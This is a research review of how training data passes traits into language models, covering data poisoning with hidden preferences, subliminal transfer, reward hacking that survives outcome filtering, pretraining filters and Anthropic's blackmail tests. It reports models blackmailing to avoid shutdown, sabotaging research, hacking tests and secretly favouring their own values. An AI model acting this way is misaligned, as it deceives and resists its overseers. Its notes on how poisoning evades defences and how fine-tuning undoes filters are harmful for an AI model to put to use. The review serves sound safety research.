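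Δ = −ηεJᵀJg.

The effect of this step on the teacher's loss is the slope of L times the movement:

gᵀΔ = −ηε(Jg)ᵀ(Jg).

The product (Jg)ᵀ(Jg) is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative. The student's loss on owls therefore falls or stays the same, although the student never trained on that loss and x was unrelated to owls.

The argument uses the same J and g for both models, so they must start from the same weights. With different starting weights, the product can have any sign. The proof also assumes small steps and a student trained on the teacher's full outputs. Chauhan and Shah, in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, describe an extreme case in which a small network trained on its teacher's responses to pure noise inherited the ability to recognise handwritten digits, provided the two had the same initial weights.

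The effect is harder to explain in hard distillation, where the student sees only sampled text. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* treats this as the main puzzle. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* offers an answer based on two open models. The instruction that gives the teacher its preference acts much like a single vector added to the teacher's activations, and fine-tuning leads the student to learn a similar vector. If that holds for traits that matter, developers might be more likely to find the trait in the student's activations than in the training text.

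Measuring the size of the effect requires care. *measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* warns that fine-tuning on any data can change a model's answer to a question such as "What is your favorite tree?", and that researchers may pay more attention to the traits that transferred than to those that didn't. A fair test compares students of several teachers with different preferences, so that each preference serves as a control for the others.

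The shared base model requirement limits when subliminal learning can occur, but developers may still meet it, since companies often train a new model on answers from an earlier version of the same one. The Gemini and open-model experiments used teachers and students with different starting weights, so subliminal learning in this narrow sense is unlikely to explain their results.

### Hidden preferences that cross model families

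Draganov and colleagues built the Phantom Transfer testbed to study deliberate data poisoning. In their experiments, hidden preferences do pass between unrelated models. A teacher model with a hidden liking for Catholicism, Joseph Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom wrote short answers to ordinary instructions, and filters removed all overt references to the teacher's favourite subject. Students from several model families were trained on these answers. When asked for their favourites, they still named that subject far more often than students trained on comparable clean data, which almost never did.

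Students differed greatly in how strongly they picked up a trait. After training on data from a Gemma 3 teacher, Qwen3 14B named Reagan in 96 percent of its answers and Gemma 4 12B in 6 percent. For Catholicism, the rates were 12 percent for Qwen3 and 38 percent for Gemma 4.

The researchers then tested defences on the dataset. They gave an LLM judge a full explanation of the attack and its target, had another model paraphrase every answer, compared word frequencies with those of a clean version of the same data, and used text embeddings to search for unusual examples. None of these defences consistently removed the preference, although some stopped other kinds of poisoning. The researchers report 11 defences in the abstract, but that number seems to include a control that deletes a random 10 percent of the data.

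As one defence, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish clean answers from answers in each of the four poisoned sets. It was right about 30 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random guessing among the five classes. Individual answers therefore contain some signal, but too little to sort them reliably.

The signal may still be in the meaning of the text. One answer that the judge removed from the UK dataset listed "bin liners" among things people forget for a party, and the paraphrase changed them to "trash bags". British vocabulary is subtle, but a person who knew what to look for could recognise it. A researcher who has worked with these data suspects that an expert on Catholicism would find a slight lean towards Catholicism in every document. If so, Phantom Transfer is an extreme form of the mild examples that Google DeepMind lists, and a more perceptive reader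 might be able to filter it out.

The share of poisoned answers mattered more than their number. In one comparison, 2,000 poisoned answers in a dataset of 5,000 had as much effect as 4,000 in a dataset of 10,000. In the main tests, the compromised teacher wrote the whole dataset. This is the hardest case for a filter because there are no clean answers to dilute the poisoned ones it misses.

### Finding the hidden preference and replacing it

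Rosser, who also worked on the OLMo 3 study, and two colleagues used the same data to test attribution methods. They report that a method called GradDiff can identify the hidden preference even when the preference isn't specified in advance.

The detailed figures available for the project come second-hand from Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), which a language model wrote for a largely unattended website. They need checking against the original post. According to Barlark, the researchers used 4,000 poisoned answers, each paired with a clean answer, and Gemma 3 12B as both teacher and student. GradDiff's labels for the four datasets were British spelling, devotional language, US politics and Soviet history. A reader could check these themes, which supports the view that the signal has some meaning.

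Replacing poisoned answers with their clean counterparts generally worked better than dropping them. Replacing random answers also helped, so some of the benefit came from adding clean data. With only 1 percent of the answers replaced, the student's rate of naming the subject reportedly fell as follows.

| How the replaced answers were chosen | Rate of naming the subject |
|---|---|
| No replacement | 63% |
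| Random | 61% |
| LLM judge | 54% |
| MAGIC | 37% |
| SwapMagic | 31% |

MAGIC computes scores by differentiating through the whole training run, and SwapMagic is the researchers' new version for replacements. If the figures are right, about 40 well-chosen answers out of 4,000 can halve a hidden preference. The judge's much weaker result would then show that scores can work much better when they measure an answer's effect on training rather than its visible content.

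This testbed is unusually favourable, as the researchers reportedly acknowledge. A developer would not normally have a clean counterpart for every answer, or a small training run whose changes are so easy to predict. The methods were also resource-intensive, and preliminary results on more realistic data were negative.

### Training on good outcomes only

Teacher models can also pass on a trait through correct answers. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) concerns reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting how its work is graded, for example by writing a program that passes the given tests without solving the problem. The researchers had a model write solutions under an instruction that encouraged such tricks, removed every solution that used a trick, and trained the model on the rest without the instruction. The model then hacked more often than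 it had before the training.

The tendency therefore remained even after perfect filtering on outcomes. The researchers' explanation is that the accepted answers still contained reasoning about the tests and how to satisfy them, even when the final program was legitimate, and that training on these answers strengthened this way of thinking. A subliminal effect may also have contributed, because the teacher and student were the same model.

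A developer could extend the filter to the reasoning, but mild examples would again be a problem. Thinking about the tests is often part of writing good code, so a judge would have to decide how much is too much.

### A case where censorship did not transfer

Distilled models do not always inherit their teacher's traits. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on answers to financial reasoning problems from DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model. They work at CTGT, a company that markets AI to the finance industry, and the report presents the distilled models as products of CTGT's method. The company therefore has an interest in the result, but it has published the prompts, evaluation code and models.

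The test used pairs of questions, one about a subject that is sensitive in China and one about a similar event elsewhere. For example, one pair covered the famine of the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor in Soviet Ukraine. Four judge models from different American companies scored each answer for censorship from 0 to 100. The gap between the two scores shows whether a model selectively avoids one country's history or is reluctant to discuss difficult subjects in general.

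| Model | Average gap on 76 political pairs |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (teacher) | +45.45 |
| GPT-OSS-120B before this training | +0.43 |
| GPT-OSS-120B trained on its own corrected answers | +0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-120B trained on the teacher's answers | −1.39 |

The student showed no measurable trace of the teacher's censorship. Results were similar on another 76 pairs about politically significant economic events, such as a freeze on rural bank deposits. The version trained on its own corrected answers is a control that separates the effect of the teacher from the effect of more training. Results for a smaller model with 20 billion weights are much weaker evidence, since fewer than half of its pairs gave valid scores.

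Yu and colleagues describe earlier experiments as largely limited to small toy scenarios and artificially steered teachers. That is true of the owl experiment and Phantom Transfer, but not of Google DeepMind's work, where the teacher was an ordinary production model.

Two differences could explain why censorship passed to the small Llama model in the open replication but not to GPT-OSS-120B. The CTGT data covered one technical field, finance, while the replication's 20,000 prompts covered many subjects. Finance problems may give little evidence about how an assistant treats political questions. GPT-OSS-120B had also finished post-training and already had a settled way of answering such questions, whereas the Llama model had only been pre-trained. No experiment has yet varied these two factors separately with the same teacher, so the CTGT result doesn't show that censorship fails to transfer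 outside narrow distillation into a finished assistant.

### Changing the teacher

A developer who finds an inherited trait can replace the teacher's answers instead of searching for the bad ones. In Google DeepMind's experiment, replacing the answers to 5 to 10 percent of the prompts was enough to counter date confusion and blackmail. The OLMo 2 result is consistent with this approach, since dropping every pair that involved any of four source models worked better than deleting individual pairs. In the open replication, generating 20,000 answers with Gemma 3 27B cost only about $3, and a training run cost about $30.

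A different model has to write the new answers from the prompts. Paraphrasing the old answers was not enough in Phantom Transfer, probably because a paraphrase keeps the original model's choices about what to say and what to leave out. A developer also needs to know which prompts matter. Role-play prompts mattered for blackmail, but the researchers found this by guessing, and the test itself does not identify them. Replacing all the answers avoids the guess, but it also gives up the skills for which the developer chose the original model, unless the new model is equally good.

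Every replacement teacher has traits of its own. The students of Kimi and GLM moved towards their teachers' scores, just as the students of Gemini did, so a developer has to test the new teacher for more than the trait that prompted the change. A developer can avoid using an outside teacher by training a model on its own corrected answers, and Yu and colleagues found that this worked as well as training on DeepSeek's answers for financial reasoning. But this method can't remove a trait that the model already has.

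Replacing some of the answers can also leave part of the trait behind. In the open replication, blackmail fell to 8.7 percent, about four times the replacement teacher's own rate, because the other 96 percent of the answers still came from Gemma. The 660 honest answers about China reduced censorship almost to the level of an honest teacher, but the test questions were also about China. The student had still learned everything else from the censoring teacher, and the test would not have detected evasion on other subjects.

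## Filtering pretraining data and training again from scratch

The repairs described so far changed only the post-training data, so they could not remove a trait that comes from pre-training. Some of OLMo 3's habits may be traits of this kind. A developer could instead filter the pre-training data and train the whole model again. The few groups that have tried this had two different aims.

Some researchers wanted to keep a model from learning certain knowledge, such as how to make a virus more infectious, and others a disposition, such as insulting people or resisting shutdown. Specialised knowledge appears in relatively few documents, and a model trained without them can't easily infer it from other text. A disposition may come from text on almost any subject. Grosse and colleagues linked a model's answer about being shut down to passages including one about the ship's computer Hal and one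 about a man dying of thirst. A filter for text about AI would catch the first and miss the second.

### Removing text about dangerous biology

Anyone can download and alter an open-weight model, and a short fine-tuning run usually undoes the safeguards that developers add in post-training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model would be safer if it had never learned dangerous material. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of them in mid-training.

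Their filter started with a list of terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and harmful applications. The strong version deleted every document that contained at least two of these terms, which was 8.42 percent of the pre-training documents and 9.36 percent of the mid-training documents. A weaker version ran a classifier on the flagged mid-training documents and kept about half of them. The filtered models trained on some documents twice so that all models trained on the same number of tokens.

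The researchers tested the filtered models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about harmless facts that are close to dangerous ones. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46 percent, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they scored each answer separately, without showing the model the other options. The filtered models did no better than chance on this second test. On the multiple-choice test, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations on chosen subjects. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

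The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about the missing biology, more than ten times as much as the post-training safeguards could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking but did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge. This suggests that circuit breaking had hidden the knowledge, while filtering had kept the models from learning it. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much, but they expect attackers to find good training data harder to get than more training steps, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

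The filtered models still answered questions about dangerous information well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so a model with a search tool could recover much of what the filter removed. Circuit breaking helped prevent models from using such passages, but no defence withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. The researchers also added documents with false biology to the mid-training data. This often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because practice with text that sounded like biology made them better at guessing.

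### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve biology, a closely related field. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights on educational web text. Their document classifier flagged 18 percent of the documents, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical. About 77 percent of all documents contained some medical tokens, so a document filter still left a lot of medical text in the data.

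They therefore labelled individual tokens. In one version, the model read the medical tokens but was not trained to predict them. In the other, they also replaced each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never saw it.

They measured the effect by how much less compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. For the largest model, it was about 30 times less with document filtering and more than 7,000 times less with token removal. Both factors grew with model size. Because a model's loss falls slowly as compute increases, a large factor in compute corresponds to a much smaller factor in loss. If ten times the compute cut the loss by a fifth, a factor of 7,000 would correspond to a loss about 2.4 times as high. The practical effect was still large, as the filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams. Their biology scores fell slightly, and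 their scores in other subjects were unaffected.

Fine-tuning the largest token-removal model back to the unfiltered model's level took 13 times as many tokens as it did for a model treated with RMU, a post-training method for erasing knowledge. After refusal training on medical questions, the filtered model also refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing ordinary questions more often. Rathi and Radford suggest that refusal was easier for it to learn because it only had to distinguish familiar text from unfamiliar text. However, their probes of models trained this way did poorly at separating neurology from infectious disease, so a developer probably could not teach such a model to discuss one and refuse the other.

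Filtering has to start early in training. Leaving the first 40 percent of training unfiltered made the filter about ten times less effective, so a developer who wants to remove knowledge gains little by filtering only the mid-training data.

### Removing or adding text about AI systems

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, applied similar methods to a disposition. They suspected that training on stories about AI systems that lie and seize power leads a model to predict such behaviour from an AI assistant, and therefore to produce it when playing that role. They called this hypothesis self-fulfilling misalignment. They compared four models with 6.9 billion weights, one of which shared its pre-training with the unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance*.

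For the second model, they removed general discussion of AI and text about menacing non-human minds such as Hal. This deleted 9.3 percent of the pre-training data and 7.9 percent of the mid-training data, which they replaced with repeats of the remaining text. They trained the other two models on unfiltered text plus about 1 percent of synthetic documents, including news articles, lectures and stories, in which an AI faced a high-stakes choice. The AI took the harmful action in one model's documents and the good action in the other's.

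The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model designs its successor and can either follow the developers' specification or secretly make the successor loyal to the model's own values. The table shows the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

| Training text | Questions based on articles | Questions based on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
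| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and doing both worked about as well as adding alone. The size of the difference calls for some caution because the researchers generated about 2,800 documents of each kind for every article question, which makes the first column close to a test on the training material. The good examples worked just as well on the textbook questions, for which the researchers generated no documents. But Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions in the same format, so only the content of the textbook questions was new.

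The evidence that ordinary text about AI does harm is weaker. A model that chose at random would score 50 percent, so the unfiltered model's 45 percent may not reflect a strong tendency in either direction. The documents about misaligned AI raised the rate by only 6 points on the article questions and not at all on the textbook questions. The filtered model chose better than the unfiltered one, but the researchers trained each model once and did not train another with the same amount of random text removed. The filtered model's average score on ability tests fell by only about one point, so the loss of data probably does not explain the difference.

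Tice and colleagues then put all four models through the same post-training, with 2.15 million conversations from OLMo 3's SFT data and 270,000 preference pairs. When told in the system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on text about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model pretrained on unfiltered data. The benefit from pretraining therefore lasted through post-training, though the post-training did not include the reinforcement learning that large developers now use. The changes to the pretraining data also did not protect the models against emergent misalignment.

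Adding the good documents only in the last 1 percent of base-model training, with a tenth as much synthetic text, worked almost as well as adding them throughout. After post-training, the models given the documents late made misaligned choices 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent for the others. Rathi and Radford found the opposite for medical knowledge. A developer who wants to change a disposition may be able to start from an existing base model instead of training a new one from scratch.

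General ability fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points on average over seven tests, but the loss was uneven. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, the unfiltered model scored 66 percent, the model trained on the good documents throughout scored 55 percent, and the model trained on them only at the end scored 63 percent.

### Why plain influence scores picked the wrong text

These filters selected text by its subject, and Rathi and Radford point out that some text may teach a skill without mentioning it. They suggest selecting text by its influence instead. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) had already tried this for toxic language.

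They first used influence functions in the standard way. They trained a model with 160 million weights on 1 billion tokens of web text, then used EK-FAC to score each training example by its influence on a set of toxic answers. They took these answers from *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a benchmark of text openings that may lead a model to produce abuse, because the model's own answers contained too little toxicity and too few kinds of it. Deleting up to 10 percent of the data and retraining cut toxicity by at most 10 percent. Deleting half the data cut it by a third but also made the model clearly less fluent.

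One of the two main reasons the standard scores picked the wrong text is that a toxic answer is mostly ordinary English, so its gradient reflects punctuation and words like "the" as well as insults. Coalson and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the average gradient of harmless answers, ∇f_safe, from that of toxic answers, ∇f_toxic. Paulo and colleagues used a similar contrast for bad advice.

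The other reason is that one score for a whole document hides short toxic passages. Suppose a document has 1,000 tokens, of which 5 are toxic and score 10 each, while the other 995 score −0.05 each. The total is 50 − 49.75 = 0.25. A harmless document whose 1,000 tokens score 0.01 each has a total of 10, so a filter would delete the harmless one first. The researchers therefore scored each token separately:

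S(token) = −(∇f_toxic − ∇f_safe)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(token).

Choosing the highest-scoring tokens still did not work, because some high scores were spurious. The researchers prioritized documents with many high-scoring tokens, included the tokens immediately before and after each one, and limited the selection to 2 percent of the data.

They also did more than remove the selected tokens. Ordinary training makes every token in the data more probable. Their version makes the selected tokens, T, less probable:

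loss = −[sum of log p(token) over tokens not in T] + λ × [sum of log p(token) over tokens in T],

with λ set to 1. The penalty goes further than deletion in the same way as swapping the answers in a DPO pair.

The table shows the results for a model with 1 billion weights. The toxicity score is the highest score among 25 continuations of each prompt, averaged over prompts. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text.

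| Method | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.585 | 18.7 |
| Documents with banned words removed | 0.458 | 18.5 |
| Documents flagged by a toxicity classifier removed | 0.375 | 18.6 |
| DPO after training | 0.437 | 19.1 |
| Penalty on influential tokens | 0.118 | 22.2 |

The penalty did much better than the classifier filter, even though the filter had the advantage of being graded by the same classifier. The two methods differ both in which text they choose and in what training does with it, so this comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the influence scores. The penalty also made the model noticeably worse at ordinary text.

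The penalised model still had some representation of toxicity. When the researchers subtracted a multiple of the model's toxicity direction from its activations, the toxicity score rose to its maximum of 1. They conclude that the model had learned a direction that suppresses toxicity. Someone with access to the weights could presumably reverse this suppression, a weakness filtered models may not share.

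The method also worked on existing models, without training again from scratch. Fine-tuning them with the penalty on about 400 million tokens substantially reduced toxicity, and perplexity rose by at most 6.5 percent even after 800 million tokens. For models with 2.8 and 12 billion weights, fine-tuning on 400 million tokens used only 0.13 percent of the original pre-training compute.

### Toxic text that made toxicity easier to remove

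Toxicity filters and their drawbacks were known before these experiments. *RealToxicityPrompts* found that further pre-training made models less toxic when they wrote without a prompt, but toxic prompts could still make them produce abusive text. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that filtering toxic text out of the pre-training data made a model less toxic but also worse at recognising toxicity.

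Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether that lost ability matters later. They trained models with about 1 billion weights on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0 to 25 percent, and they trained two models with different seeds for each mixture. The base models became more toxic as the share rose. But when they steered the models away from toxicity, those trained with some 4chan text were less toxic than those trained on clean text alone. Too much 4chan text reversed the gain.

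Their explanation concerns how a model stores a rare concept. A model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. The researchers measure the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

E(i) = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|,

where each v is a direction of length 1. In a tiny transformer with 12 concepts and 4 dimensions, the entanglement of a rare concept fell as the researchers added data about it. If toxicity is rare in the training text, its direction overlaps with those of unrelated concepts, and steering against it damages them too. In the larger models, probes recognised toxicity slightly but reliably better after training on 4chan text.

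The gain depends on the steering, and a developer who releases the weights can't make users keep it. Without it, the model is more toxic than one trained on clean text. Tice and colleagues saw a similar gain from post-training. Afterwards, their model trained on documents about misaligned AI was less misaligned than their unfiltered model. They suggest that early exposure makes a behaviour easier to target later.

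O'Brien and colleagues reconcile this with their own success by distinguishing knowledge from dispositions. They speculate that a model sometimes has to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it, while knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the documents. They also tested another group's models, trained on data filtered for harmful content, and found that these did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered models. Filtering can still affect dispositions, since removing text about AI lowered the misalignment scores of Tice and colleagues' models. But adding good examples lowered them far more, and penalising toxic text also worked far better than deleting it. For dispositions, showing the model what to do in the relevant situations seems to work better than removing those situations from its training data.

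### The cost of a full rerun and the limits of small models

Each of Tice and colleagues' models took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours to train. That is about $50,000 per run at roughly $2.50 an hour, the rate implied by Xiao and Aranguri's figures for OLMo 2. Repeating the training of OLMo 3 7B would cost far more, because it was pre-trained on about ten times as much text. A proper test also needs several seeds and a baseline trained with randomly chosen data removed, which multiply the cost. Tice and colleagues say cost prevented them from training with several seeds.

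The compute needed to select the text varies widely. The classifier in *Deep Ignorance* used less than 1 percent of the training computation, but influence scores take more. Coalson and colleagues needed 145 hours on an H100 to score 1 billion tokens with a model of 1 billion weights. At that rate, 550 billion tokens would take about 80,000 hours, four times as long as Tice and colleagues' entire training run. With a model of 160 million weights and a faster implementation, Coalson and colleagues needed only 7.5 hours per billion tokens, or about 4,100 hours for the same corpus.

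Scoring with a small model worked well for toxicity. When Coalson and colleagues trained one model with scores from another, the toxicity score changed by at most 0.044. Paulo and colleagues' scores for bad advice carried over less well. Toxicity scores may carry over better because toxic tokens have a similar effect on any model.

Small training runs are also useful for trying out mixtures of data. Li and colleagues trained each model in at most 12 hours on 16 H100s, about 1 percent of the compute for one of Tice and colleagues' runs. But a small run can show that filtering removes an ability only if the model would have learned that ability without filtering. Rathi and Radford's models with fewer than 1.8 billion weights did so badly on medical exams even without filtering that the exams could not show an effect. Small models also limit tests of dispositions. Tice and colleagues used two-way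 choices because their models could not handle the long tasks with tools in which a capable model might deceive someone.

Rathi and Radford's filters became more effective at removing knowledge as the models grew, which is encouraging. They warn that this trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples the filters miss or from search results. Their labels also came from models far more capable than the ones they trained, and a developer at the frontier may have no stronger model to label its data. In Coalson and colleagues' experiments, the penalty raised perplexity by 0.9 points for the smallest model and 3.5 points for the 1-billion-weight model. They blame their small training corpus and expect better results with more data, but have not trained larger models from scratch to check.

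## What OpenAI and Anthropic reported about behaviour they traced to training

OpenAI and Anthropic have each described tracing an unwanted behaviour in their own commercial models to training. OpenAI's April 2026 account covers frequent use of the word "goblin", and Anthropic's May 2026 account covers blackmail in a contrived test. Both concern the full-scale training of leading models, which outside researchers can't repeat or check. Neither company published the training data or reported retraining a production model with only the suspected cause removed.

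### Creature words in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins more often with GPT-5.1, usually in metaphors. One example in Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) is "ovens are filthy little goblins". After users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked to include "goblin" and "gremlin" in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the model's launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent.

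A rise of 175 percent means 2.75 times as many mentions of goblins, but Bogdanovici points out in *how an rl glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture* that OpenAI gave no absolute rates. If one answer in 100,000 had mentioned a goblin before the rise, fewer than three in 100,000 would have afterwards. OpenAI did not find the level especially alarming at the time.

The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found it concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy's system prompt asked for playful language. The personality accounted for 2.5 percent of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common per response under Nerdy as elsewhere. The prompt explained part of this, but the habit also seemed to grow from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training.

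### Auditing the rewards

To find the source, OpenAI audited the rewards it used in reinforcement learning. Its coding agent, Codex, compared answers that the model had written to the same problem during training. In effect it measured

uplift = average reward of answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" − average reward of answers without them.

The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out in the audit, with positive uplift in 76.2 percent of the datasets. This percentage does not measure how many answers mentioned goblins or how large the extra reward was.

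The comparison controls for the problem but not for the style of the answer. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout, so the signal may have rewarded the playfulness rather than the word. Replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and rescoring the answer would distinguish these explanations, but OpenAI reports no such test.

The signal applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, so it did not explain why goblins appeared in other answers. OpenAI tracked the habit during training with and without that prompt and found that it grew by nearly the same proportion in both cases. For example, if the rate with the prompt tripled from 1 to 3 in 100, the rate without it might have tripled from 1 to 3 in 10,000. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training to the rest of the model. The parallel rise supports this conclusion but does not prove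 it, because another cause that affected all answers alike would produce the same pattern.

The habit could then spread through the training data. Developers reuse answers that a model writes during reinforcement learning as SFT examples, and training on answers that mention goblins makes the model even more likely to mention them. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin". Further checks found that mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics too, but that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

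### Why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal from training, and filtered out training data that contained creature words. Goblin mentions in GPT-5.4's answers dropped after the retirement, but this doesn't show that the model had changed. If Nerdy produced two thirds of the mentions, withdrawing its prompt would remove most of them without any retraining.

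GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. This is the best evidence in the account that the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy prompt. It doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 learned the habit from its SFT data, from rewards, or from both, because OpenAI changed both too late. Employees noticed the goblins immediately in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction there never to mention creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", as quoted by Mother Jones. The instruction suppresses the habit without changing the weights, and OpenAI published a command for removing the instruction.

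OpenAI's account doesn't include the rate of goblin mentions for any model trained after the repair, and no public figures seem to exist for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6. OpenAI's filter might remove the goblin mentions but leave the overfamiliar tone that users first complained about, since Bhalla and colleagues found that deleting words is less reliable for removing a general manner. Bogdanovici expects the model to develop another stylistic marker, but offers no test of this.

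### Blackmail in Claude

Google DeepMind's blackmail test for Gemini was a modified version of Anthropic's. In the original, the company is about to shut the model down, and the engineer in charge is the one having the affair. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96 percent of runs. A member of Anthropic's alignment team told the writer Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the exercise was meant to give policymakers something "visceral" (quoted in Willison 2026). The rate therefore measures behaviour in an extreme story, not how often Claude threatened anyone in ordinary use.

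In the longer technical version of *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations for the behaviour. Claude's safety training might have rewarded it by accident, or training for other abilities might have generalised badly. Or the safety training might have had a gap, so that in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on what pre-training had taught it to expect of an AI. They favour the third. At the time of Claude 4, nearly all the safety training consisted of chats, without the tools that let a model send emails or take other actions.

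Their evidence comes from experiments on smaller models than Opus:

- In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. It still misbehaved fairly often under its own name.
- Training a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs, before the same chat training as a comparison model, made it misbehave less. The stories had nothing to do with blackmail.
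- Reinforcement learning on safety tasks did not cancel such gains. The comparison model also improved during this stage.

The results support a role for pre-training. Behaviour changed with the AI's name, which suggests that safety training had attached good conduct to the Claude character more than to AIs in general, and text used in training before the chat stage clearly affected behaviour. The third result is weaker evidence than Kutasov and colleagues suggest. They chose the safety tasks as the most likely to reduce the behaviour, so the improvement does not rule out that other tasks, such as coding, had encouraged it.

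### Did stories about evil AI cause it?

Anthropic made a more specific claim on X. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes the company as saying that the original source of the behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and ...". Tice and colleagues had called this hypothesis self-fulfilling misalignment, and many people online call it hyperstition. Futurism's *Blame Game* accused Anthropic of blaming the internet at large.

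The most detailed objection comes from Simon Lermen in *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition*. He accepts that pre-training affects how a model behaves but argues that the experiments do not isolate text about evil AI as the cause. The model may have drawn on stories in which one person blackmails another and cast itself as a disgruntled employee. The test encourages this reading, since the affair serves no purpose in the plot unless someone uses it. Alternatively, reinforcement learning may have given the model a weak drive for power. In either case, training on many stories about good AIs could still have suppressed the behaviour.

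One reader replied that the experiments show a strong influence from pre-training that survives later training, and that evil-AI text is a plausible part of it. The reader conceded that the experiments don't show that such text definitely caused the behaviour, and thought the contrived plot and a tendency to role-play probably had large effects too. This seems about right. To identify the documents responsible, Anthropic would have to remove stories of hostile AI from one model's pre-training data and stories of human blackmail from another's, then compare the two models.

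Lermen also points out that if such text did make models dangerous, the company that trained on it would still be responsible for the result.

### Repair by adding data

Anthropic repaired the behaviour with additional training. Its first attempt used about 10,000 scenarios similar to the test, and an LLM judge kept only answers in which the model resisted the temptation to misbehave. This barely helped. The researchers then had the model write its answers under an extra instruction that encouraged ethical reflection, and removed the instruction before training. Those answers explained why the bad option was wrong, and training on them worked much better. The table gives Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour over three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

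| Added training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good choices only | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, good choices with ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The first set had little effect, much as in the earlier reward-hacking case, where filtering by outcome did not remove the reasoning behind the outcomes. In the set of advice to users, a person faces the dilemma and the model never has to act, so the data look nothing like the test. The effect depended heavily on the quality of the answers. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave, the rate was 19 percent, close to the rate with no added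 data.

Training on scenarios like the test can also hide a problem. It did not improve the model's results on a broader automated check of its conduct, whereas training on the advice did. Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on test-like scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5, which was not trained on the test-like scenarios.

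The other main addition was text in the style of pre-training data, including articles that discussed the constitution and stories about AIs that lived up to it. A mixture that emphasised the stories cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The starting rate is higher than in the table because these figures cover only blackmail, in models that had little ordinary chat training after the documents. Another mixture, of more than 300 million tokens, cut the blackmail rate from over 60 to 25 percent, and larger sets reduced it further. The researchers don't know which feature of the stories matters. Many show an AI handling difficult conversations calmly, but any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work equally well.

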